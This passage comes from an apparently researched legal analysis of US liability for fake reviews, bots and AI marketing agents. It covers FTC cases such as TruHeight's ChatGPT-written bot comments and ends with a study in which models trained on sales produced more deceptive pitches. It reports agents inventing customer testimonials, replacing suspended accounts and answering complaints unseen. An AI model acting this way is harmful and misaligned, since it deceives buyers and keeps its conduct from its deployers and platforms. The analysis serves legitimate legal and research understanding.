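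iLands comes closest to this among the documented cases, but it has an identifiable company at its centre. That company equipped the agents to send their unsolicited emails and knew about them at the latest when people complained. If an agent made false sales claims after the company had learned of them, and the company could have stopped it, the FTC could use the LeadClick test. iLands might invoke Section 230 on the ground that its users had created the agents. The FTC could reply, as the judge reasoned in *Bouck*, that text from the company's own AI system is not simply information from somebody else.

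### Brands promoted by agents they never hired

An agent can also advertise a product without the brand's knowledge. Suppose the gummy brand runs an affiliate programme that lets anyone sign up for a link and earn 20% of each sale. A stranger's agent joins and invents 40 customers. The stranger is liable because they deployed the agent to earn commission.

The brand's liability is less certain. It never chose this affiliate, but it offered to pay for sales and can close the account. The FTC would argue that advertisers are responsible for the people they pay to promote them. The brand would answer that it knew nothing and cite the knowledge requirement in LeadClick's case. In *FTC v. IAB Marketing Associates* (2014), a federal appeals court found a company likely to be liable for false claims by independent telemarketers it had hired. The company knew about the claims and could have stopped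 them, so the court did not have to decide how much the FTC must prove against a company that did not know.

A brand that ignores its affiliates takes a considerable risk. It can see in its tracking data if an unknown affiliate suddenly produces a third of its sales, and it can look at the pages those customers came from. If it finds invented customers there and keeps paying commission, it has the knowledge and the authority to control that made LeadClick liable.

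When a retailer pays the commission instead, the brand has no contract with the affiliate and may have no way to stop the agent. The brand should not be liable just because it gained sales. Otherwise, a competitor could get it into trouble by setting an agent to praise it dishonestly. Extra sales alone also should not make the brand liable when an agent promotes the gummies uninvited so that it can try to bill the brand later.

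The brand should still report the comments to the forum and keep a record of when it found them. If it instead pays the bill or reposts praise from the invented customers on its own page, it makes the deception part of its own advertising.

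## How regulators have treated bots and sockpuppets

Regulators acted against invented customers long before AI agents could create them. Since 2010 the FTC and state attorneys general have pursued marketers who posed as shoppers, a seller of fake followers, and an app that sent its users messages from people who did not exist. In the case against the supplement seller TruHeight, a language model wrote the fake users' comments. Most of the companies settled and two are still in court, so most of the facts below are the authorities' allegations rather than findings by a judge.

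### Marketers posing as customers

Reverb Communications, a public relations agency, promoted video games for their developers. Between November 2008 and May 2009, its staff reviewed clients' games in Apple's iTunes store under account names that made them look like ordinary players. The agency often received a share of the sales. The blog MobileCrunch exposed the practice in August 2009, after a developer gave it a pitch document that described interns writing reviews.

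The FTC alleged under Section 5 that the reviews falsely appeared to come from independent users and that the agency had hidden its tie to the developers. It named the agency and its sole owner, Tracie Snitker, but none of the developers. The August 2010 settlement required the agency and Snitker to remove the reviews and disclose such ties in future, but not to pay anything.

In Operation Clean Turf, investigators for New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, posed as the owner of a Brooklyn yogurt shop and asked search-marketing firms for help with bad reviews. Some firms offered to write fake good ones. The investigation found that firms had created hundreds of false profiles on sites such as Yelp, disguised their internet addresses and paid writers in the Philippines, Bangladesh and Eastern Europe $1 to $10 a review.

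In September 2013, 19 companies that had bought or sold fake reviews agreed to stop and to pay a total of more than $350,000 under state laws against deceptive practices and false advertising. One buyer, the charter bus operator US Coachways, had hired freelance writers and urged its employees to pose as customers.

At those prices, the gummy seller's 25 reviews would have cost up to $250, half its budget. Software has removed most of that cost, but the undercover method would still work. An investigator could ask the vendor of a marketing agent whether its product can produce fake customer reviews.

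According to the FTC, managers at the skin-care company Sunday Riley used accounts with false identities to review the company's products on the website of the cosmetics chain Sephora between November 2015 and August 2017. They also asked other employees to do the same. After Sephora removed some of the reviews, staff suspected that it had recognised their internet addresses. The company then obtained a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's address and location.

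In July 2016 Sunday Riley, chief executive of the company of the same name, emailed her staff step-by-step instructions for reviewing its products. She told each of them to create three accounts, always give the products five stars and "dislike" negative reviews until Sephora removed them. "This directly translates into sales!!" she wrote. Someone who claimed to be a former employee posted the email on Reddit in October 2018.

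A year later, the company and Riley settled two charges under Section 5, one for passing off the reviews as the opinions of ordinary users and one for failing to disclose who had written them. They paid no money, but agreed not to misrepresent reviewers again, to disclose ties between reviewers and the company, and to instruct employees to do so.

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, Commissioner Rohit Chopra, joined by Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, thought it too lenient. Chopra objected that the company did not have to refund customers, give up any profits or admit wrongdoing, and he doubted that the settlement would deter anyone else.

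Fake reviews are hard to detect, so a company that expects only an order to stop has little to lose by posting them. It would have been hard to work out how many sales the reviews produced, but Riley's email suggests she thought they were worth the effort. The Review Rule has since allowed civil penalties for this kind of conduct.

### Selling fake followers

Devumi sold fake popularity on Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn and other platforms. Its customers included actors, athletes, musicians and law firm partners. The New York Times exposed the company in January 2018, reporting that at least 55,000 of the automated accounts Devumi used had copied names, pictures or other details from real Twitter users.

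New York acted first, in January 2019, when Attorney General Letitia James announced a settlement in which Devumi paid $50,000. Her office objected to both bots and sockpuppets that one person operated, and described the settlement as the first finding by a US law enforcement agency that selling fake social media engagement is illegal.

The FTC's settlement followed in October. The FTC alleged that Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers and made over 32,000 sales of fake YouTube views. The FTC used the means-and-instrumentalities theory because Devumi's customers, rather than Devumi itself, misled the public by displaying the inflated numbers.

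The FTC's complaint named the company, by then defunct, and its owner, German Calas Jr. The order banned them from selling social media influence and imposed a $2.5 million judgment on Calas, the amount the FTC said the business had paid him. He had to pay $250,000, and the FTC agreed to suspend the rest unless he had misrepresented his finances. All five commissioners voted for the settlement.

The case would probably survive the narrower view of toolmakers' liability that the FTC took when it set aside the Rytr order, because it is hard to think of an honest use for fake followers.

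### Collecting ratings too early

Ratings from real people can also mislead if a company collects them too early. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform, collected ratings for its online business clients at the moment of purchase, before customers had received their orders. The FTC also alleged that these ratings raised the clients' averages and review counts on Sitejabber's site and in Google's search results.

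The FTC accused Sitejabber of misrepresenting ratings and of giving its clients the means to do the same. The final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0, bars the company from misrepresenting any ratings or reviews it collects, moderates or displays. The FTC announced no payment.

The allegations concerned when buyers were asked for ratings and did not involve AI, but a marketing agent could easily repeat the mistake. An agent optimized to collect as many ratings as possible may start asking for them just after payment, if that is when buyers respond most. A five-star rating given then reflects the checkout page, because the buyer has not yet tried the gummies.

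### An app that sent messages from imaginary friends

NGL Labs ran an app on which people, many of them teenagers, invited anonymous messages from friends. Some of the messages came from NGL's own software. Users who wanted to know who had sent a message could pay up to $9.99 a week for a subscription, but they received only vague hints.

In 2022, TechCrunch reporters created a link for receiving messages on NGL, an anonymous messaging app, and received messages even though they had shared the link with nobody. In July 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office announced a settlement with NGL and its founders, Raj Vir and Joao Figueiredo. According to the complaint, executives had dismissed users who complained as "suckers".

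The authorities alleged that NGL misled users about who wrote the messages and falsely claimed that AI filtered out bullying. They also alleged violations of federal laws on recurring charges and children's privacy. NGL and its founders agreed to pay a $500,000 civil penalty and $4.5 million for refunds, and to stop offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18.

NGL is the clearest precedent for treating software that poses as a person as deceptive, even when it doesn't praise a product. The subscription made the case easier to prove, since people were paying to find out who had written to them. It would be harder to show that a sympathetic comment from one of the gummy personas affected a purchase. The software also didn't act on its own initiative, since NGL had decided to send the messages and charge for the hints.

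### TruHeight's 176 fake profiles

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC*, is the most detailed public record of how a seller used AI-written comments. It names Vanilla Chip, a Nevada company that does business as TruHeight, and its co-founders, Eden Stelmach and Justin Rapoport, who were joint chief executives. The company sold supplements that it said would make children and teenagers taller, including growth gummies at $45 a bottle.

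A consumer group had warned parents about the growth claims in 2023. The company relied mainly on a study it had sponsored, which measured 32 participants over six months. The FTC considered the study too small, too short and poorly controlled. The FTC later served the company with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information. In December 2024 the company told the agency that it had removed all customer reviews from its website.

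Until the previous month, the site had displayed several thousand five-star reviews. Employees who had not used the products wrote many of them, including one in which a supposed parent said their daughter had grown about three inches in four months. The FTC's press release announcing the case attributes all of the reviews to employees, but the complaint attributes only "numerous" reviews to them.

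The company also offered real customers rewards for five-star reviews. In 2021 and 2022, it offered a free product to Amazon customers who left one and sent a screenshot. From at least December 2023 to November 2024, it offered 10% off the next order to customers who posted one with a picture on its own site.

In May 2023 the founders hired a contractor to run automated Facebook and Instagram profiles that would reply to the company's posts and to people who had engaged with its pages. Stelmach, copying in Rapoport, told the contractor to use VPNs and different internet addresses "to avoid facebook detection".

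That October, Stelmach complained by email that almost 50 of the bots had been suspended in a week. He wrote that "the bots are not sounding or looking like real people" and that users were flagging them. The contractor replied that it had bought 156 accounts and made around 20 itself, and that 97 of them still worked. It had expected losses on this scale because the platforms had advanced tools for finding bots.

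The contractor also explained that ChatGPT was writing the comments. It said that good prompts could only partly control the output, but that only about 15% of the comments were a problem. In November 2023 it sent both founders the names of all the fake accounts it had created, figures on their activity and sample comments. Some of the samples were presented as customers' experiences with the products.

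### What the founders chose and what ChatGPT wrote

People made nearly all the important decisions in the TruHeight campaign. The founders decided to use fake profiles and hide them from the platforms, and the contractor bought the accounts and wrote the prompts. The software operated the profiles and worded each comment.

The complaint does not say whether the contractor asked ChatGPT for customers' stories or whether the model invented them when asked for friendly replies, much as the AI Village agents invented testimonials. The FTC did not have to find out, because the founders had ordered accounts that passed as real people and had received samples of what the accounts posted.

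In the gummy campaign, the agent does both the contractor's work and ChatGPT's. It could open the accounts, write the comments and replace any profile a platform removed, without emailing anyone. The owner might still receive a weekly report showing that the forum had suspended 12 of 40 accounts. An owner who read that and asked for more convincing comments would be in much the same position as Stelmach.

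### The TruHeight charges and settlement

The complaint has five counts. The first two concern the growth claims and the supposed clinical proof. The third alleges that all the fake and paid-for praise, including the bots' comments, was deceptive under Section 5. The last two allege violations of the Review Rule.

National Law Review lists the bots among the conduct that violated the Rule, but neither of the two counts under the Rule is based on them. One concerns reviews that the company or its agents wrote in the names of nonexistent customers (section 465.2), and the other concerns discounts for five-star reviews (section 465.4). Both cover only conduct after the Rule took effect on 21 October 2024.

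The omission is probably due to timing, since the emails about the bots are from 2023. Comments on a company's Facebook page are also not consumer reviews under the Rule, although they can be testimonials. The case therefore did not test how the Rule applies to AI-written comments. The FTC could still challenge such comments under Section 5, as it did the reviews that Sunday Riley's staff wrote by hand.

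The parties announced the settlement in April 2026, and the FTC made it final that July by a 2–0 vote. Under the order, the company and both founders are jointly liable for $4 million but have to pay only $750,000, in three instalments over about eight months. The FTC suspended the rest because their sworn financial statements indicated they could not afford it. If any of them hid an asset or misstated its value, that party will owe the full amount, minus what they have already paid. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

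The order bars the company and its founders from making health claims without scientific evidence, misrepresenting whether a reviewer exists or has used a product, and paying for reviews that express a particular opinion. None of these bans mentions bots or AI. They would apply to a fake reviewer who says her son grew two inches, but perhaps not to a fake account that only posts "Great photo!" under the company's pictures.

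### Growth Cave and the ten warning letters

The FTC first used the Review Rule against Growth Cave, in a case mainly about the company's allegedly false promises of high income from the business opportunities it sold. The suit began in February 2025, and the FTC (2025) included the Review Rule in its amended complaint that May. Employees had allegedly posed as satisfied customers of a course on closing sales for wealthy business owners, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Targets $50 Million Growth Cave Scam That Preyed on Aspiring Entrepreneurs*.

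The FTC named the company's two chief executives and its operations manager. In settlements that ended in January 2026, each accepted a judgment of about $48.6 million, which the FTC partly suspended because they could not pay. The manager paid $35,000. One chief executive had to sell his house, and the other had to sell a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari. The proceeds of the house and related assets go towards refunds. The orders also ban misleading testimonials and misleading claims about the use of AI.

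On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not publicly name. The template, the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), states that staff have "reason to believe" the company is violating or has violated the Rule, though this is not a formal finding. The recipient has five business days to explain what it will do and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

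The template's example of a violation is a company that pays employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family, including people who have never used its products. It does not mention AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sees the letters as a sign that the FTC will actively look for breaches of the Rule, rather than only pursue those it finds during other investigations. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of a review-writing tool, on the same day that it warned businesses that might be using fake reviews.

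The FTC can act against fake reviews without the Rule. In the same period, it announced a final order against NextMed, a telehealth company it had accused of using fake reviews and misleading claims to sell weight-loss programmes.

### Premium Home Service and Digital Forensics

In May 2026 the Department of Justice, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a company near Chicago, and its owner, Yosef Bernath. They allege that the company invented customers and created more than 15,000 profiles on Google Search and Maps for local repair firms that did not exist. According to the lawsuit, callers reached an overseas call centre, and the company passed the work to contractors, many of whom lacked proper qualifications or did not turn up.

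According to Inside Privacy, the complaint alleges that the owner, the employees and their close relatives wrote five-star reviews of the fictional firms and that the company bought other reviews. Some reviews used photographs of real people taken from the staff pages of unrelated websites. The FTC alleges that the company used the fake reviews to dilute genuine one-star reviews from customers.

The lawsuit relies on Section 5, the Review Rule, state law and a federal law against obtaining people's financial information by deception. It seeks civil penalties, compensation for consumers and a permanent ban on further violations. Minnesota filed its own suit. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General sues Illinois-based home services broker for deceiving homeowners* (2026) describes a reviewer called "Lance Smith" who gave dozens of five-star reviews, including to electrical contractors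 in Minnesota. That many reviews under one name are easy to spot. An agent that gave every review a different name and writing style would leave fewer such clues, although its accounts might still share an internet address or a payment card.

In October 2026 the FTC sued Dmitry Belkin and 12 of his companies, including Digital Forensics Corporation. The companies offered to help victims of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of a victim unless the victim pays. Johnson (2026), in *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services*, reports that the companies took at least $60 million, rarely did most of what they promised, and invented chat transcripts to convince customers that the threat had passed.

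The companies allegedly used old-fashioned methods to fake praise, filling their websites with false reviews and paying Uber drivers to post testimonials with staged photographs. They sent unhappy customers to an imitation of the Better Business Bureau's complaints site. *FTC: Company netted at least $60 million* (Smalley, 2026) adds that they offered some customers partial refunds only if they removed negative reviews.

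The FTC (2026) obtained a temporary court order halting the business while the case continues. Johnson names the FTC Act and the Telemarketing Act as the lawsuit's legal basis and does not mention the Review Rule. Paying drivers to pose as customers would fit the Rule's ban on fake testimonials, but that alone is not enough to count the case as a use of the Rule.

### Whom regulators pursue and how they prove it

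| Case | Whom the authorities named | Evidence or first exposure | Payment | What software did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverb (2010) | Agency and owner | Press report based on a pitch document | None | Nothing significant |
| Operation Clean Turf (2013) | 19 buyers and sellers of reviews | Undercover inquiries | Over $350,000 in total | Hid internet addresses |
| Sunday Riley (2019) | Company and chief executive | Chief executive's email | None | Hid internet addresses |
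| Devumi (2019) | Company and owner | Newspaper investigation | $250,000 to the FTC, $50,000 to New York | Ran fake followers |
| Sitejabber (2024) | Company | Ratings given before delivery | None announced | Collected and displayed ratings |
| NGL Labs (2024) | Company and founders | Reporters' test and executives' remarks | $5 million | Sent messages as imaginary people |
| TruHeight (2026) | Company and founders | Founders' emails with a contractor | $750,000 | Wrote and posted comments |
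| Growth Cave (2026) | Companies, chief executives and manager | Testimonials by employees | Assets sold towards $48.6 million | No known role in the testimonials |
| Premium Home Service (2026) | Company and owner | Invented addresses and copied photographs | Undecided | No known role in the reviews |
| Digital Forensics (2026) | Owner and 12 companies | Sales script and hundreds of consumer reports | Undecided | No known role in the reviews |

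Regulators have mostly pursued the business that stood to gain, and in eight of the ten cases they also named an owner or executive. They have also acted against suppliers that sold the deception itself, such as Devumi. The FTC did not charge OpenAI over the TruHeight comments that ChatGPT wrote. It did not charge the contractor either, even though the contractor had bought the accounts and agreed to hide them from Facebook.

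Some of the strongest evidence exists because a platform noticed the fakes first. Sephora's removals led Sunday Riley to hide its staff's IP addresses, and the suspensions on Facebook and Instagram led Stelmach to write the email that the FTC later quoted. An AI agent that replaces suspended accounts by itself might leave no such email, but investigators could learn even more from its prompts and record of actions, if the seller or vendor has kept them. Undercover requests and tests like TechCrunch's need no insider and would work just as well on software.

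Enforcement is slow compared with how quickly an agent can run a campaign. The TruHeight order became final more than three years after the founders hired the contractor, and Premium Home Service had allegedly been inventing companies since at least 2018. A month-long gummy campaign would be over long before the FTC sent its first request for documents. A court can stop a business early, as the temporary order against Digital Forensics shows, but only after the FTC has gathered enough evidence to sue.

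None of the ten cases was decided on something an AI agent chose to do without being asked. This is little evidence of how regulators would treat such a case, because an agency with limited staff will naturally start with defendants who put their instructions in writing, and until recently few sellers could have handed a whole campaign to software. In a case against the gummy seller, the FTC would have to rely on the general rule that deception does not require intent. It could also avoid much of the argument by charging the seller only for comments that stayed online after the agent had reported them, since the seller had by then chosen to leave them up.

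## What can be recovered, and what must be proved about knowledge

A seller can break Section 5 and parts of the Review Rule without knowing what its agent has posted, but what it knew can determine how much it pays. The FTC can obtain an order to stop, and sometimes refunds, without proving that the seller knew anything. To obtain a civil penalty for breaking a rule, the FTC must prove that the seller knew the conduct was illegal or that the circumstances fairly imply such knowledge.

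| Remedy | Where the FTC starts | What it must prove about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | Its own hearing or a federal court | Nothing |
| Refunds for breaking a rule | A court | Nothing, unless the provision itself requires it |
| Refunds for other deception | Its own hearing, then a court | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Penalty for breaking a rule | A federal court | Actual knowledge, or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances |
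| Penalty for a practice condemned in an earlier case against someone else | A federal court | Actual knowledge that the practice was illegal |
| Penalty for breaching the company's own order | A federal court | The statute sets no requirement |

### Orders to stop

The FTC can hold its own hearing and order a company to cease and desist, or ask a federal court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. Under the U.S. Code, the FTC must wait at least 30 days after its complaint before the hearing, and the company then has 60 days to ask an appeals court to review the order. A court can act faster against a campaign that is still running.

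An order to stop takes no money from the seller, but each violation of it can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, and each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation. If a gummy seller under such an order restarted its agent, it could owe a penalty for the first post from an invented customer, even if nobody at the company had seen it.

### Refunds after *AMG Capital*

For decades the FTC also used Section 13(b) to recover money for consumers. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lending business that a trial court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. It held unanimously that the power to seek a "permanent injunction" does not include restitution, which returns customers' money, or disgorgement, which takes away profits. Villafranco (2021), in *Supreme Court Finds Section 13(b) Does Not Allow for Monetary Remedies*, calls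 the conclusion "straightforward and unambiguous". The FTC can still use the provision to stop illegal conduct (Congressional Research Service, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*).

Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that to recover money, the FTC now has to follow Sections 5 and 19 of the FTC Act, starting with an order from its own proceedings. In cases of ordinary deception, the FTC must win that order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

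But if a company has broken a rule such as the Review Rule, Section 19 lets the FTC go straight to court. The court can order refunds, award damages or cancel contracts, but it cannot award punitive damages. Under the U.S. Code, the FTC has three years from the violation to sue, or one year from a final order if it began its own proceedings within those three years.

The ban on writing fake reviews, section 465.2(a), has no knowledge requirement, so the FTC could take the direct route and seek refunds for gummy buyers even if the owner did not know about the agent's 25 reviews. If the only violation was an honest influencer's failure to disclose her fee, the Review Rule would not apply and the FTC would have to take the longer route.

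Refunds in the gummy case would be small. If the campaign reached its target of 1,000 sales at $30 each, buyers paid $30,000 in total. Section 19 covers only injury that results from the violation, so the seller could also argue that some buyers never saw a fake review.

### Civil penalties and the knowledge standard

A civil penalty goes to the government rather than to buyers and can be many times larger than the seller's revenue. To obtain one for a rule violation, the FTC must show that the defendant actually knew that the act was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it, or that "objective circumstances" fairly imply this knowledge.

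Ignorance of the law is usually a weak defence. In *United States v. National Financial Services* (1996), a debt-collection case, a federal appeals court asked whether a reasonable person in the circumstances would have known about the legal requirement and known that the conduct violated it. A company that sells online would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know inventing customers was illegal.

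Ignorance of the facts is a better defence when an agent does the work, because the owner may know that fake reviews are illegal without knowing that the agent has written 25 of them.

The "knew or should have known" test in parts of the Review Rule, such as the ban on buying fake reviews, determines whether a business broke the Rule. When businesses objected to the test, the FTC replied in the Federal Register (2024) that the statute's higher standard still applies to penalties. A seller that carelessly bought fake reviews might therefore have to refund customers without paying a penalty.

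The FTC does not always state this distinction clearly. Its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) describes the ban on creating fake reviews as if it also depended on what the business knew or should have known. The Rule's text, which the FTC attached to the letter, has no such condition for reviews a business writes itself.

It is unclear how much stricter "knowledge fairly implied" is than "should have known", since both depend partly on what a reasonable person would have realised. A review platform asked the FTC whether a business should be liable for a rogue employee who obtains fake reviews to help it. The FTC said this would depend on the facts, and that even a business that should have known would owe penalties only if it also met the stricter standard. An agent that invents customers to reach a sales target is fairly similar to that employee, although its deployer can usually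 obtain a much fuller record of what it did.

### Evidence of what the company knew

Instructions are the most direct evidence of what the company knew. "Write reviews from happy customers" shows knowledge if the company gave the agent no real customer feedback to work from, while "sell 1,000 jars" proves very little. A dashboard helps the FTC if it lists the agent's 40 customer accounts and someone at the company has opened it. A total such as "600 engagements" would not reveal that the customers are invented.

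A complaint from the forum's moderator gives the seller a reason to investigate. But if the agent reads the company's mail and answers the complaint itself, the seller can argue that no person received it.

Unread logs are harder to assess. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but courts have not settled, in *Bouck v. Meta* or elsewhere, whether the same is true of whatever its software has stored. The words "objective circumstances" help the FTC because a court can consider the information the company had available as well as what it read.

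In one of the FTC's examples in the Federal Register, an employee's emails to a manager together show that the employee is using several accounts to review products on one site. The FTC considers that these emails could give the business reason to know that the reviews are fake. An agent's weekly reports could do the same. A log that nobody had reason to open is weaker evidence, because the manager in the example at least received the emails.

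An FTC warning letter makes later penalties much easier to obtain. It identifies the conduct that concerns the agency's staff and includes the full Rule, so afterwards the recipient can hardly deny knowing the law. Benesch's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance* (2026) warns that continued violations after written notice may carry significantly higher risk. The letter would not prove that the company knew about posts made before it arrived.

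When no rule applies, the FTC can still seek penalties if it has already condemned a practice in a final order against another company and the defendant actually knew the practice was illegal. In October 2021, it sent more than 700 companies notices about fake reviews and deceptive endorsements to help establish that knowledge. Consent orders do not count, so the FTC could not use TruHeight's settlement to seek penalties from other companies on this basis.

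### Whether it helps not to look

A seller might try to avoid penalties by never checking what its agent posts, and at first this may work. EPIC, the privacy organisation, asked the FTC to treat the lack of an adequate programme for overseeing endorsers as proof that a business should have known about fake testimonials, but the FTC refused. If a lack of oversight does not by itself show that a business should have known, it seems unlikely to be enough for a penalty.

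The defence weakens once there is a warning sign. FTC staff say that if a business routinely asks people who give testimonials how they became interested in its products, it should not avoid looking at answers that might reveal a tie to the company. By the same reasoning, a seller that has its agent send weekly reports should read them.

Deliberately avoiding the truth can also count as actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court applied this principle to someone who believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Switching off the agent's logs after a forum complaint would fit that description well. Not looking also doesn't prevent an order or refunds, and it lets illegal posts accumulate until somebody else finds them.

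### The maximum penalty for the gummy campaign

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Agencies normally raise such amounts for inflation every year. According to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026), the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had prevented the release of the October 2025 price data.

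Courts decide how to count violations, and the choice makes an enormous difference.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each five-star review | 25 | $1,327,200 |
| Each day of a 30-day campaign | 30 | $1,592,640 |
| Each forum persona | 40 | $2,123,520 |
| Each review and each comment | 625 | $33,180,000 |

The highest figure assumes that all 600 comments are fake testimonials, although some may only offer sympathy. It also assumes that the seller had the necessary knowledge from the first day. If the agent posted 20 comments a day and the owner found out after 20 days, the FTC might seek penalties only for the last 200 comments, up to $10,617,600. The agency could also argue that the seller kept spreading the earlier comments by leaving them online.

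A court would almost certainly impose far less than the maximum. It must consider the seller's culpability, any history of similar conduct, its ability to pay, the penalty's effect on its ability to stay in business and anything else that justice requires. A company with $30,000 in sales cannot pay $33 million, but a large brand whose agent published the same 625 posts might have to pay a substantial part of it.

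According to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026), the FTC often starts settlement talks near the maximum penalty but does not routinely impose it. The amount can also depend on the revenue from the illegal conduct and how quickly the company corrected it. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* covers consumer-protection settlements with penalties of $4 million and $15 million. TruHeight had to pay $750,000.

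### State attorneys general

State law can fill part of the gap that the federal knowledge requirement leaves. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without proof that the seller knew about the deception, though a court considers wilfulness when it sets the amount. If each of the 625 gummy posts counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1,562,500.

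States can also sue alongside federal authorities, as Illinois did in the Premium Home Service case.

### Competitors and the Lanham Act

A competitor can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising, if a rival's misleading advertising has reduced its sales or harmed its reputation. It does not have to prove that the rival intended to deceive, but intent can affect the award. In *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020), a trademark case under the same Act, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can recover a defendant's profits without proving wilfulness, but called the defendant's mental state a highly important consideration.

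*Skillz v. Papaya* shows how large these awards can be when software poses as people. Both companies offer mobile games in which players compete for money. Papaya advertised its games as fair contests of skill but entered bots in them. GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming* relays Skillz's account of the evidence, which is that the games had more than 13 million bot participants and about 11 million human players, and that the bots "won" roughly 70% of the $6.7 billion in advertised prize money.

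Papaya argued that it had never expressly said all its players were human. The court agreed but held that words such as "players" could imply that they were, according to Kelley Drye's *Game Company Hit with $420+ Million False Advertising Verdict*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Jury Awards Mobile Game Company $420 Million in Lost Profits* (2026) reports that Skillz produced documents at trial in which Papaya executives acknowledged that players lost to bots.

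In April 2026, a jury awarded Skillz $420 million in damages in its false advertising case against Papaya Gaming. In July, the judge replaced the award with an order for Papaya to give up $719 million in profits and added about $10 million in legal fees, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Court orders Papaya Gaming to pay Skillz $719m in false advertising case*.

A rival gummy maker could use the ruling to argue that "our customers sleep better" implies that those customers exist. It would have more trouble than Skillz did proving that it lost sales. According to *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (2026), a legal blog post, the evidence in the Skillz case showed significant barriers to entering the market. That made it easier to argue that Papaya had taken players from Skillz. But someone who bought gummies because of a fake review might otherwise have chosen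 any of dozens of brands.

Competitors are also testing in court whether a company is liable for what influencers say. MLex reports that a judge let the online retailer Shein pursue a claim that its rival Temu contributed to false advertising by influencers, though claims face a low threshold at that early stage. An agent that sends influencers false claims about a competitor's gummies could expose its deployer to a similar suit.

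### Consumer class actions

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act or the Review Rule, so they rely mainly on state consumer-protection laws. Since 2025 they have brought a series of class actions against brands whose influencers allegedly hid payments. They usually argue that the hidden advertising inflated prices, so everyone who bought the product paid too much.

Plaintiffs want more than $500 million from Shein, according to Morgan Lewis' *Influencer Marketing Class Actions on the Rise* (2025). Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another Influencer Class Action, This Time Against Alo Yoga* describes a case in which plaintiffs sought more than $150 million from a clothing company. The results have been much more modest than these claims. The Fashion Law's *Gymshark Pulled into Growing Influencer Marketing Litigation Wave* reports that Alo Yoga settled before the court considered the merits, and that a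 judge dismissed some of the claims in a case involving the drinks brand Celsius. The cases against Shein and the swimwear brand Beach Bunny were still pending, and the Gymshark suit began only in June 2026.

Courts disagree about whether these buyers have suffered an injury. Some have accepted the overpayment theory at an early stage of the case, while others want a closer link between the hidden sponsorship and the product's value or price. Buyers of the gummies would have the same difficulty showing an injury if the product worked and cost no more than similar brands.

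Arbitration clauses are another obstacle. In a case against the fashion retailer Revolve, the court sent the plaintiff's claims to arbitration, struck the class allegations and refused to let her serve legal papers on two influencers through social media (The Fashion Law, *Revolve Nabs Win as Court Sends “Undisclosed” Influencer Ad Case to Arbitration*). A similar clause in the gummy shop's terms could block a class action by its customers, but it would not bind the FTC, a state or a competitor.

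Buyers may do better by suing over claims about what the product does. The *TruHeight* page from Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, lists a pending class action from March 2026 over the company's growth claims. If gummies sold as a sleep aid do nothing, a buyer can ask for the whole $30 back without working out how much a fake review added to the price.

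## Instructing and supervising a marketing agent

A seller avoids most of these claims if its agent never publishes a false statement, but telling the agent to be honest doesn't ensure that it will be. In experiments, AI models trained to win sales made more false statements, even when they were instructed to stay truthful.

### What models do when only sales count

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write more persuasive sales pitches. Each model wrote pairs of pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated shoppers, all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different personalities, read each pair and chose one pitch. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches. The other also taught it to predict the shoppers' comments. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to find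 pitches that misrepresented the product.

Their headline result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Nobody bought anything, and the sales figure means that the trained Llama model won about 56% of contests against its untrained version, 6.3 percentage points more than an even split. The deception figure is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, and it comes from the other training method.

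| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28%, then 2.41% |
| Llama, with shoppers' comments | 55.9% | 2.28%, then 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91%, then 1.43% |
| Qwen, with shoppers' comments | 50.5% | 0.91%, then 1.27% |

Across the gummy campaign's 625 comments and reviews, the larger Llama increase would mean about 16 misleading posts instead of 14. Qwen's results are worse for a seller, because its false claims rose by at least 39% while its sales barely changed. The false claims were often small and plausible. For example, the product description for a watch case did not mention its material, but the trained model called the case soft, flexible silicone.

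Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's text, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons. But both models are small by current standards, and most sellers rent a model without retraining it. Their closest equivalent to retraining is an agent that records which wording sold best and reuses it.

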